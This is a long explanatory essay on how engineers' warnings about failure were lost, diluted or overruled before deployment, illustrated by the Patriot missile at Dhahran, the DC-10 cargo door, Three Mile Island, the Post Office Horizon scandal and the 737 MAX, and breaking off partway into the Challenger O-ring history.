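# Why designers' warnings about failure are often ignored when a technology is deployed

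## How a warning fails between designer and user

The people who build or test a technology sometimes foresee a failure that the people who order it, approve it or use it do not. Accident investigators, historians and sociologists have searched for such warnings after disasters in aviation, spaceflight, nuclear power, weapons and software, and in the 2020s the same question arose about AI systems. Part of the question is how often a warning existed at all. The rest is why, where one did exist, the deployment went ahead unchanged. (Deployment means putting a system into real use, or into a new use that its builders did not plan for.)

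On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, a Patriot missile battery guarding the nearby air base, never fired. Its computer had run for more than 100 hours without a restart, and by then its radar was searching the wrong part of the sky. The Army office responsible for the Patriot's software had known for two weeks that accuracy fell with running time, and had already written the correction.

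### The clock

The Army meant the Patriot to be used in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office's inquiry into Dhahran. Its batteries were mobile and would stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army put them in permanent positions and used them against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5.

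To follow a Scud, the radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects an object that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should be at the next look, then processes only the echoes from a window around that point, called the range gate. The computer confirms the object as a Scud if it appears inside the window, and otherwise treats the first sighting as a false alarm. The prediction depends on the target's velocity and the time since the last detection, so an error in the time moves the window.

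The Patriot's clock stored the time since the system was switched on as a whole number of tenths of a second. The software multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, the digits of 0.1 never end, like those of one third in decimal, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored value was too small by a fraction of 2⁻²⁰, or about one part in a million. After 100 hours, the converted time was about a third of a second behind the true time.

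Even so, this should have done no harm. A tracking program needs the time *between* two radar pulses, and if both times are short by the same millionth, then so is the difference between them, which hardly matters. Say the pulses come t₁ and t₂ seconds after switching on, and write e for 2⁻²⁰. With both times truncated, the program gets (t₂ − t₁)(1 − e), which is as good as right. But programmers had modified the software several times to cope with ballistic missiles, and one of their changes was a more accurate routine for converting the clock. The program needed that routine in about half a dozen places, and they did not insert it in all of them. So the program subtracted a truncated time from an accurate one:

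t₂ − t₁(1 − e) = (t₂ − t₁) + e·t₁

The last term does not cancel, and it grows as long as the computer stays on. If Skeel's account is right, an incomplete improvement made for the new use turned a harmless rounding error into a tracking error.

GAO listed how far the window moved:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
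| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the target falls outside the window and tracking fails. Alpha Battery had been running for five times that long. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, which eliminated the error.

GAO checked the Army's explanation against the program code and accepted it. The Army's own investigators were a little more cautious. According to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), they called the software fault the most likely cause but thought that nobody would ever know for certain. A restart would have given the battery a working clock and a chance to shoot, but it would quite possibly have missed. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a later review of the Patriot's whole record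 in the war, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of the engagements examined.

### Two weeks in February

The first sign of trouble came from Israel, where commanders had attached portable data recorders to the Patriots under their control. Pedatzur (1992), in *The Israeli Experience Operating Patriot in the Gulf War*, told Congress how a team of Israeli experts, with representatives of the US Army and of the manufacturer Raytheon, met every day to go over the previous night's attempts at interception. The Israelis asked for the recorders once video footage no longer gave them enough detail. US commanders had decided against using recorders on their own batteries, because they feared that the devices might cause an unexpected shutdown. (A shutdown was, as it happens, the cure for the clock.)

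On 11 February the Israeli data reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software. The data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours of continuous running. Officials confirmed some loss of accuracy, changed the software to compensate, and released the new version on 16 February.

Officials of the same office told GAO that the Patriot cannot track a Scud once the range gate has shifted by 50 percent. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so a 20 percent shift after 8 hours means a 50 percent shift after 20 hours. The office in Huntsville had both the 8-hour measurement and the rule for extending it two weeks before the strike, but GAO found that officials did not use them to work out how long a battery could safely run.

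On 21 February the office sent a message warning Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and offset the target, and promising new software. It gave no number of hours. The officials told GAO they had assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for tracking to fail, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance. They thought the Israelis' 8 hours was unusual. The assumption had some basis, because crews usually switched the computers off briefly after several hours, according to The Seattle Times. But Alpha Battery's crew did not, and they could not tell from "very long" whether their own running time was a problem. A crew that had gone 30 hours without a restart could have read the message, thought 30 hours fairly ordinary, and carried on with a radar that could no longer track a Scud.

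According to *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), which draws on the trade press of the time, the cassettes carrying the new software left the United States on 23 February without the highest delivery priority, reached Riyadh on the 24th, and got to Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the strike. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. Installing the software would also have meant shutting down each battery for an hour or two.

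The evidence conflicts on whether the 21 February message was sent. The Seattle Times, using internal Army documents obtained by the Associated Press, reported that no alert bulletins went to operators in the field. A memo of 20 February listed the correction among other software improvements, and later memos mentioned neither the tracking problem nor any need to restart. An Army program office report said the change had seemed insignificant because "no prior related tracking problems had been seen". GAO, writing six months later after interviewing the officials, described the message in some detail, so one probably went out. In either account, no one told the battery how many hours the system could run before it needed a restart.

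Saǧlam argues that including a number in the warning could have been enough to prevent the failure, and this seems right as long as the message reached the crew. Six batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and ports, so they could have taken turns restarting, each going offline for a minute and a half.

### Who knew, who decided, who relied on it

A *designer* here is anyone whose job is to build, analyse or test a system, including safety engineers and human-factors engineers, who study how people handle machines. A *requirement-setter* is the person or body that decides what a system must do, when to release it and how people are to use it. An *operator* runs the system or relies on it in daily use. At Dhahran, the operators were Alpha Battery's crew, who ran the system, and the soldiers in the barracks, who relied on it.

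One office can hold two of these roles. The Project Office in Huntsville did the designer's work of analysing the fault and writing the correction, but it also did the requirement-setter's work of deciding when to send the correction out and what users needed to know. Commanders in the Gulf were requirement-setters too, since they chose to keep the batteries in fixed positions. At Dhahran, the technicians who understood the fault thought it was minor and less pressing than other improvements on their list, because they were wrong about how people were using the machine. The failure was therefore not a case of a manager ignoring a far-sighted engineer. The crew knew exactly how long the computer had been on but had no idea that it mattered. The House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* found no fault with the troops who operated the Patriot.

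The technicians were wrong about the system's *tested limits*, the range of conditions for which there is evidence that it works. The Patriot's tested limits covered aircraft and, after flight tests in 1986 and 1987, some short-range ballistic missiles, but not four days of continuous operation. The only endurance test GAO mentions took place after the war.

The limits within which a system was tested are not always written down as rules. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, notes that GAO gives the impression that nobody intended the system to run for so long, but never states that the requirements set a maximum time. "A few hours" may only have been what everyone expected. In that case, the commanders who kept a battery running for 100 hours broke no rule and had no set point at which to check whether they were still operating under conditions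 that anyone had tested.

### Four ways for a warning to fail

Between the designer's knowledge and a changed decision, a warning can fail in four ways:

- *The designer is not asked.* Someone decides to deploy a system, or to use it in a new way, without consulting the people who know its weak points.
- *The warning is not delivered.* A designer knows of the danger, but the knowledge stays in a memo, an office or a cargo plane.
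- *The warning is not specific enough to act on.* It arrives, and the person who reads it cannot tell what to do differently.
- *The warning is heard and overruled.* Someone with the authority to act understands it and goes ahead anyway.

Dhahran is mainly a case of a warning that was not specific enough to act on. In The Seattle Times' account, unlike GAO's, the warning was not delivered, and the cassettes belong in that category whichever account is right. The designer also seems not to have been asked. The Army turned a weapon that was supposed to move every few hours into a fixed guard post, and GAO mentions no commander who asked Huntsville how long the computer could stay on, nor anyone in Huntsville who asked the batteries how long they were running. This is an argument from silence, so it is weaker evidence than the text of a message.

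Nobody at Dhahran heard the warning and overruled it. The refusal of the data recorders comes closest, but that was a decision about gathering evidence, and the commanders who made it had no warning about the clock. If the message had said "restart every 20 hours", a battalion commander might have overruled it, judging that 90 seconds without radar during a Scud alert was the greater danger. That commander would have been wrong about the clock but perhaps quite sensible given what commanders knew of Scuds. Saying that someone overruled a warning describes where it failed but doesn't settle whether the decision was bad.

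The kind of failure matters because different kinds need very different remedies. Giving engineers the power to stop a launch would not have helped Alpha Battery, since the engineers saw no reason to stop anything. A number in the message might well have saved the barracks, but a number doesn't help when the person in charge has already read it and disagrees. When several failures overlap, as they did here, it is useful to ask which one, if fixed alone, would have changed what the operators did. At Dhahran, either a faster delivery or a number, which would have taken a minute to add, might have been enough.

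### What counts as a warning

The Army's investigators blamed what The Seattle Times called a "previously unknown" glitch, although Army technicians had identified the weakness two weeks earlier. The glitch was unknown to the people relying on the Patriot that night. "Unforeseen" has the same limited sense throughout this subject, meaning that the people who deployed a system did not foresee the failure, whatever its designers knew. Showing that a designer did foresee it requires a record from before the event, like the data of 11 February, because vague doubts tend to seem much more specific once the outcome is known.

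Warnings also differ in how specific they are. A designer may warn of a known fault, such as a clock that drifts enough to make the radar look in the wrong place after 20 hours. Or a designer may warn only that people are using a system beyond its tested limits, for example that nobody has run this computer for four days, so its behavior is unknown. The warning about the clock had to wait until somebody measured the drift in February 1991. But as soon as the batteries settled into permanent positions, an engineer could have warned about the untested running time without knowing anything about the clock.

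A serious weakness of an early warning of this general kind is that it applies to nearly everything in a hurried deployment. The Project Office modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict. Saǧlam cites Colonel David Heebner, who commanded the US Patriot crews in Israel, as saying that changes that normally take two years took two weeks. An engineer who objected to every untested condition would have been objecting to any use of the Patriot against Scuds, at a time when Scuds were falling on cities and the Army had nothing else to stop them. Commanders had good reason to discount such an objection, and they could not have learned from it that the clock was the part to worry about.

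A warning about limits can justify a simple precaution even when nobody can name the fault. Many Patriot crews were already restarting their computers every few hours, without knowing that this kept the radar accurate. Telling every battery to do the same until someone had run an endurance test would not have required understanding binary fractions, and it would have kept Alpha Battery's clock well below 20 hours.

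## What official accident inquiries found: the DC-10, Three Mile Island, Horizon and the 737 MAX

A single accident like the one at Dhahran cannot show whether its pattern is common. In the 1970s the British sociologist Barry Turner looked for patterns in the official reports on 84 accidents and disasters in Britain over eleven years. He studied three most closely: the colliery tip that slid onto a school at Aberfan in Wales in 1966, the express train that hit a road transporter on a level crossing at Hixon in 1968, and the fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man in 1973.

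Turner (1976) argued in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* that such disasters take years to develop. An organisation starts with beliefs about what is dangerous and precautions to match. During an *incubation period*, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people miss or misread them. Eventually an incident sets off the accumulated faults together. After the rescue, the organisation adopts new beliefs, usually with the help of a public inquiry. Turner developed the theory in his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*.

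The same causes recurred in all three inquiries. People held rigid beliefs about where danger lay, or concentrated on a visible problem (Turner called it a decoy) that hid a bigger one. Information was scattered or hard to pick out from irrelevant material. Nobody had briefed members of the public, who made the hazard worse. Organisations ignored regulations or had outgrown them, and when things began to go wrong, people were reluctant to fear the worst. Organisations also dismissed complaints from outsiders. In 1963 a local council engineer wrote to the National Coal Board about the danger of slurry tipped above the school at Aberfan. Three years later the tip collapsed and killed 144 people, 116 of them children.

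Turner's incubation period contains only the signs that people missed or misread. According to *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, he thought an event caused solely by a bad response to a recognised warning was more likely to be an ordinary accident than a disaster. His concept therefore covers few cases in which someone hears a warning and overrules it. But he added that powerful organisations can decide which hazards count and impose their view on people who disagree. This point about power explains more of the DC-10 case than the incubation period does.

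### The DC-10's cargo door

On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off over Windsor, Ontario, five minutes after take-off from Detroit. An engineer at the subcontractor responsible for the door then predicted in writing that planes would be lost. Less than two years after the Detroit flight, the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 blew off near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died.

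At altitude the air inside an airliner pushes outwards, and the DC-10's cargo door opened outwards, so only its latches held it shut. A motor turned the latches' hooks around bars in the door frame until pressure could no longer push them back. A baggage handler then pulled down an outside handle, which slid four pins behind the latches and closed a small vent. If the hooks stopped short, the pins were supposed to jam, leaving the handle sticking out and the vent open, so that the plane could not build up pressure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists these expectations among the design assumptions that proved false. Parts of the linkage could bend, letting a handler close the handle and the vent with the hooks only partly around the bars, and the cockpit warning light could go out. On the Turkish plane the motor's shaft had extended 277.5 mm instead of the full 297 mm.

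Losing a cargo door could bring down a DC-10 because the cables that controlled the tail ran beneath the cabin floor, and the floor had too few vents to let air through quickly. When the hold lost pressure, the air still in the cabin pushed the floor down, which jammed or cut the cables.

Over Windsor the plane carried only 56 passengers, and the part of the floor that gave way held a bar and no seats. Some of the cables survived. The captain, Bryce McCormick, had worried about the DC-10's lack of a manual backup and spent hours in a simulator learning to steer it with the engines alone, as Smithsonian magazine's *A Tale of Two DC-10s* recounts. He landed the plane and nobody died. McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, called it an isolated incident. Yet the door had already blown off a test airframe on the ground in July 1970, and before Windsor the company had received more than a hundred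 reports from airlines of trouble closing it, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Air Safety*, a 1976 television programme.

Fifteen days after Windsor, Dan Applegate, director of product engineering at the subcontractor Convair, wrote to his superior about the door. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) summarises the memo, in which Applegate called the proposed repairs "Band-Aid" fixes and went back over the 1970 test. He expected cargo doors to come open at some point in the next twenty years and wrote, "I would expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane." He argued that even a perfect door would not be enough, because a bomb or a mid-air collision could also depressurise the hold and collapse the floor. He wanted Convair to raise this with McDonnell Douglas at once.

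Convair's management did not tell McDonnell Douglas about the problems, and the sources give different reasons. *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia entry on the ethics of the affair, points to a "reliance clause" in the contract, which required Convair to raise any disagreement with the design at the design stage or pay for later changes. By 1972 finished DC-10s were coming off the production line, so by speaking up Convair risked having to pay to rebuild them. According to Design News, managers decided that McDonnell Douglas surely knew about the problems already. Both accounts may be true, since the risk of a huge bill could have made it easier to assume that McDonnell Douglas already knew.

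The assumption was also largely correct. McDonnell Douglas knew about the 1970 test, the airlines' complaints and the Windsor accident. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order repairs, had recommended two changes: a lock that prevented the handle from closing unless the pins were engaged, and a way to relieve pressure on the floor. The FAA could have made changes compulsory by issuing an airworthiness directive, and its staff had written one.

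The FAA never issued the directive. John Shaffer, who headed the agency, agreed by telephone with the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division that the company would instead send out service bulletins, which airlines did not have to obey. Shaffer later told the programme's makers that the FAA had known what the problem was and how to fix it, and had expected the fix in every plane "by Friday evening". According to Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery*, McDonnell Douglas talked the FAA out of the directive, and the changes the company recommended were less fundamental than the ones the NTSB wanted. *DC-10 Case* adds that the FAA had a duty to promote the aviation industry as well as to keep it safe, and that a public directive would have helped Lockheed, whose jet was competing for the same customers.

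One bulletin, with alert status, called for a one-inch peephole so that ground crew could check one of the pins. The door was about 15 feet above the ground, and at night the crew needed a flashlight to check the pin. Another bulletin, without alert status, called for a support plate to stop handlers from forcing the handle shut. None of the bulletins called for vents in the floor.

The plane that crashed was still at the factory when the bulletins came out. Workers never fitted the support plate, but three inspectors signed records stating that they had. At Orly airport on 3 March 1974, the handler closed the door in the usual way and noticed nothing wrong. Nobody looked through the peephole. Design News reports that the handler could not read either language on the explanatory stickers and that nobody had taught him what the peephole was for. The door came off at about 11,000 feet, the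 floor collapsed, and 77 seconds later the plane hit Ermenonville forest. The FAA issued a directive about the door three days after the crash.

Convair heard and overruled Applegate's warning, and so did not pass it on to McDonnell Douglas. The NTSB's similar warning reached the people in charge, who adopted a weaker, voluntary version of it. That also counts as heard and overruled, although Shaffer seems to have believed that the weaker version would be enough. The handler could not act on the warning on the stickers, which was supposed to make up for the weak repair.

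Passing on the memo would therefore probably not have saved the plane. A supplier's written statement that the repairs were inadequate might have embarrassed McDonnell Douglas into doing more, or it might have been ignored like the hundred complaints already on file. Even a compulsory directive might have failed if it required only the support plate, since the factory's records already showed that the plate had been installed. Vents in the floor would have worked regardless of what the inspectors signed or what the handler could read. Applegate and the NTSB had both asked for protection against a collapsing floor in 1972. The French commission of inquiry concluded that Windsor had made all these risks evident and that "no efficacious corrective action had followed".

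### Three Mile Island

The fix at Three Mile Island was a few lines of advice to the control room operators, so no one had to choose between making a repair and making a sale.

The Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania kept its reactor's cooling water under high pressure so that it would not boil. A tank called the pressurizer, with steam at the top and water below, controlled the pressure. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water was in the whole system. They were trained above all not to let the tank fill completely, because without a cushion of steam they would lose control of the pressure.

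The level is a good guide until a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer sticks open. Steam then escapes, the pressure falls, and water elsewhere in the system starts to boil. The bubbles push water up into the pressurizer, so the level rises even though the reactor is losing water. Emergency pumps start automatically to replace the lost water. An operator who trusts the level will think there is too much water and turn the pumps down.

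This happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The valve stuck open, the level rose, and the operators cut back the pumps. The reactor was at only 9 percent of full power, and the crew closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, so the plant suffered no serious harm.

Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, looked into the event and saw that operators elsewhere could make the same mistake. Exhibits from a later public hearing, in a transcript kept by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), record what followed. On 1 November 1977 Kelly circulated a memo headed "Customer Guidance on High Pressure Injection Operation", which proposed telling operators when they could safely turn the pumps down. A colleague, J. F. Walters, replied that the Davis-Besse crew had acted correctly, and worried that Kelly's rule would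 fill the pressurizer. Bert Dunn, who was in charge of analysing emergency cooling, then sent two memos in February 1978 to Jim Taylor, a manager in the licensing department. Dunn wrote that at full power the Davis-Besse event would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He proposed that operators keep the pumps running until temperature and pressure showed that the water was safely below its boiling point.

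Dunn's superiors did not reject this advice, but the department that dealt with customers still wanted to know whether filling the system completely could itself cause damage. The question was reasonable, and in August 1978 one of the department's managers put it in writing to another engineering group. Seven months later no one had settled it, and the advice had still not left the company.

On 28 March 1979, the relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island with the reactor near full power. The operators saw the water level rise and cut back the pumps within minutes. The valve stayed open for more than two hours. Part of the core melted, and the reactor never ran again. The radioactive releases were small and had no detectable health effects.

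The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, found that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had disregarded several earlier warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such events. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had independently identified the problem of the misleading water level and sent his analysis to the manufacturer. People at several levels of the NRC had raised it too, but the agency's offices worked separately and exchanged little information, so the warning never reached the plants. The commission also described a serious lack of communication within and among the companies that built and ran the reactor.

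The people who needed Dunn's warning worked for another company and did not receive it. This is a much clearer example of an undelivered warning than Dhahran, because Dunn's memos described the danger, the conditions and what to do, including the equivalent of the number missing from the Army's Patriot message. Nobody at Babcock & Wilcox was responsible for making sure that one department answered another's safety questions. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) groups Three Mile Island with disasters in which people raised concerns through proper channels and the organisation overruled them. The memos don't really support this. Walters disagreed with Kelly, but no manager considered Dunn's proposal and rejected it.

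The American sociologist Charles Perrow drew a different lesson from the accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that most accidents in risky systems come from a major failure that somebody could have prevented, but that a substantial minority come from small failures that combine in unexpected ways. He thought some accidents of this second kind were inevitable in systems that move too fast for people to step in. Three Mile Island was his leading example, and it fits what happened in the control room, where the operators could not make sense of their instruments. But the same combination of a stuck valve and a misleading water-level reading had appeared at Davis-Besse eighteen months earlier, and at least three engineers had understood it, so the operators at Three Mile Island could have been warned.

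### Horizon

In both cases, the designers' knowledge did not reach the operators before the accident. At the British Post Office, the same failure lasted well over a decade, and operators were put on trial.

Horizon is the accounting system that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. ICL, a British computer company owned by the Japanese firm Fujitsu, built it, and Fujitsu later ran it. Subpostmasters, self-employed people whose contracts made them answerable for losses, ran most branches. If Horizon showed more money than was in the till, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference. It could also prosecute, because English law lets organisations bring their own criminal cases. Horizon produced the evidence in those cases. From 2000, the courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the best evidence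 of faults in Horizon was in Fujitsu's internal records.

Fujitsu's support staff kept a log of known errors, including the Callendar Square fault, named after a branch in Falkirk. Sometimes a transaction just recorded at one counter in a branch did not show up at another. A clerk who moved cash between the two counters might enter the transfer twice, and the accounts would then show money that did not exist. In early 2006 a Fujitsu support specialist noted that the problem had been around for years and was affecting several branches most weeks.

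Another fault came to light in 2010 in a new version of the system. If a clerk cancelled at a particular moment while closing the accounts, a discrepancy disappeared from the branch's screen but stayed in the Post Office's central records. The fault affected about 60 branches. According to the notes of a meeting between Fujitsu and Post Office staff, letting it become widely known might cause branches to lose confidence in Horizon and affect court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing its figures. A Fujitsu engineer wrote a technical note on the fault that September. In October he testified for the prosecution at the trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, and the jury heard nothing about the fault. Misra went to prison while pregnant. The engineer later told the public inquiry that nobody had explained to him what an expert witness has to disclose.

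More than 500 subpostmasters sued, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled on the technical questions in the *Horizon Issues* case. He found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", that faults had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into those accounts from a distance. He was so concerned about what Fujitsu employees had told earlier courts that he sent the papers to the Director of Public Prosecutions. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and in 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more.

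A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Williams concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that the system's data was always accurate. About a thousand people had been convicted based on that data, and Williams thought at least thirteen people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

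The warning about Horizon did not reach the subpostmasters or the courts, but for a different reason than at Babcock & Wilcox, where Dunn's memos stalled because nobody was responsible for passing them on. In 2010 people discussed what would happen if the branches found out about Horizon's faults, and the managers who knew of the warning overruled it. In 2013 one of the Post Office's own lawyers, Simon Clarke, advised in writing that the Fujitsu engineer had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. The Post Office stopped using the engineer as a witness but did not disclose Clarke's advice to convicted subpostmasters until 2020.

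Turner's point about outsiders applies especially strongly to Horizon. Subpostmasters had been ringing the helpline about unexplained losses since the system arrived. They knew their own tills, though not the code, and each call was a hint that something was wrong with the software. After a plane crash, everyone has to agree that something went wrong, but the Post Office tended to treat a shortfall as a sign of carelessness or theft, so the symptoms of the fault became evidence against the people who reported them.

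### The 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX after its rival Airbus announced a more efficient version of the A320. Boeing chose to modify the existing 737, which, as Barkett and colleagues explain, was quicker and cheaper than designing a new plane and would spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots. But the MAX's larger engines changed how it handled when its nose was pitched steeply up. Boeing corrected for this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

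At first, MCAS worked only at high speed and only when two kinds of sensor agreed, one measuring the angle of the oncoming air and the other the forces on the plane. It could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights showed that the MAX also needed help at low speed, Boeing removed the force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS now depended on a single angle sensor. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, the software would push the nose down, then push it down again after the pilot corrected it.

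The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the 737 MAX for about eighteen months and published its final report in September 2020. The report describes two early signs of trouble inside Boeing. In 2012, a company test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond in about four seconds. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The plane entered service in 2017 with that vulnerability.

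Both records look more damning in hindsight than they were. The simulator result came from one pilot testing a much weaker version of MCAS than the one that flew, and the engineer asked a question but did not predict a crash. Still, the company kept the ten-second result in its internal documents for years, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Boeing also had good reason to repeat the test in 2016, when it made MCAS stronger.

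Boeing had commercial reasons to keep quiet about MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. In 2013 staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an older function, because calling it new might bring more scrutiny and training. In March 2016 a senior Boeing pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that Boeing pointed regulators to the system's good record on a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not hear about.

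On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea with 189 people aboard. The previous evening, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. As with Windsor, luck had prevented harm, but the near miss did little to help the next people on the plane.

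After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots that a bad sensor could push the nose down, and referred them to an existing emergency procedure. The FAA's directive did not name MCAS. An internal FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a repair there might be about fifteen more fatal MAX crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same failure shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. They switched off the motor that adjusts the tail, as the procedure required, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

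The MAX therefore changed category between its two crashes. Before the Lion Air crash, the warnings did not reach pilots, and the simulator result did not reach the FAA either. After it, pilots had a warning, but it was not specific enough to act on in the seconds available. The FAA considered its own estimate but overruled it for three months, hoping the procedure would be enough until the new software was ready. Boeing's reasons for overruling the early warning signs are harder to establish. The committee blamed commercial pressure, which some Boeing employees also reported in a company survey.

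Barkett and colleagues stress the committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own engineers. Those disputes concerned hazards other than MCAS, such as the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and the lightning protection of another Boeing model's fuel system. They are good evidence of how the FAA treated its specialists, but they do not show that any specialist had warned against MCAS. The FAA's engineers could hardly have done so, since Boeing had not given them a full account of the redesigned system. In December 2020 Congress changed the law on how the FAA certifies aircraft.

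### What an inquiry can and cannot establish

Investigators and litigants can obtain documents that nobody meant to publish, and can question their authors under oath. Applegate's memo came to light in the litigation after the Paris crash. Kelly and Dunn explained their memos to the Kemeny Commission in person. The subpostmasters obtained Fujitsu's error log only after the Post Office resisted handing it over. Because such documents are dated, they can prove that someone foresaw the failure and show who was the last to receive the warning.

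Inquiries are less good at showing why a warning stopped where it did. Witnesses explain their motives years later, often with lawyers beside them, and a company that wanted to save money can usually give a technical reason as well. Turner cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight. A memo that takes up two pages of an inquiry report may have reached a manager along with forty others.

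Inquiries also cannot show how often engineers' warnings are right. Perrow complained, in a passage that *Barry Turner* quotes, that accident investigations examine "only systems that failed", not those with the same characteristics that didn't fail. Suppose engineers write a hundred alarmed memos about a hundred different parts, and one of the parts brings down a plane. Investigators will find the memo about that part while the other 99 stay in the files, and the public will conclude that the company ignored a clear warning. Every inquiry could therefore turn up a memo like Applegate's even if 99 out of 100 such memos were wrong.

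Kroll and colleagues write that, on closer examination, the risks behind famous disasters turn out to have been well known beforehand. That fairly describes these four cases, but they are famous partly because somebody had known about the risks, and most of Turner's 84 reports never became textbook examples. Barkett and colleagues are more careful, saying that their cases show how organisations drift towards failure but not how often that drift ends in failure.

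Investigations of near misses reduce the problem of hindsight a little, because they begin before anyone knows whether a worse accident will follow. In 1972, after the Windsor incident, the NTSB identified problems with both the door and the floor of the DC-10, which had not yet killed a passenger. Dunn based his warning only on Davis-Besse, where nothing had melted. But Windsor and Davis-Besse are famous only because of the accidents that followed, and the same archives presumably contain reports by equally worried engineers about other doors and valves that never caused any trouble.

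## The Challenger launch: two readings of the same record

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, had recommended against launching in the cold. A presidential commission questioned the people involved and published its report that June. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan later studied the commission's documents in the National Archives and, ten years after the report, published a quite different account of why the launch went ahead. Inquiries tend to be poor at establishing motives, so it helps to have two careful readings of the same documents.

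### A seal that was not supposed to burn

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. At every joint between cases, two rubber O-rings behind a layer of putty circled the booster to keep hot gas in. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it within a fraction of a second, with the second ring as a backup.

A 1977 test showed that the pressure also bent the metal parts away from each other, widening the gap just when the rings had to fill it. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), NASA's own engineers were the first to object. In October 1977, Leon Ray of the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He drafted memos in 1978 and 1979 warning of leaks and catastrophic failure.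 The Commission found no reply, and Thiokol, which thought the joint was sound, apparently never received copies.

In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and NASA reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters waived the requirement. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

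On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded the first ring in one joint by 0.053 inches, although the design allowed for no erosion. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, so NASA kept flying. One of NASA's safety checks was probably making the damage worse. Before each flight, technicians tested the seals by forcing air between the rings, and the air blew holes in the putty that later let hot gas through. As NASA raised the test pressure on the joint at the rocket's nozzle, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to 88 percent.

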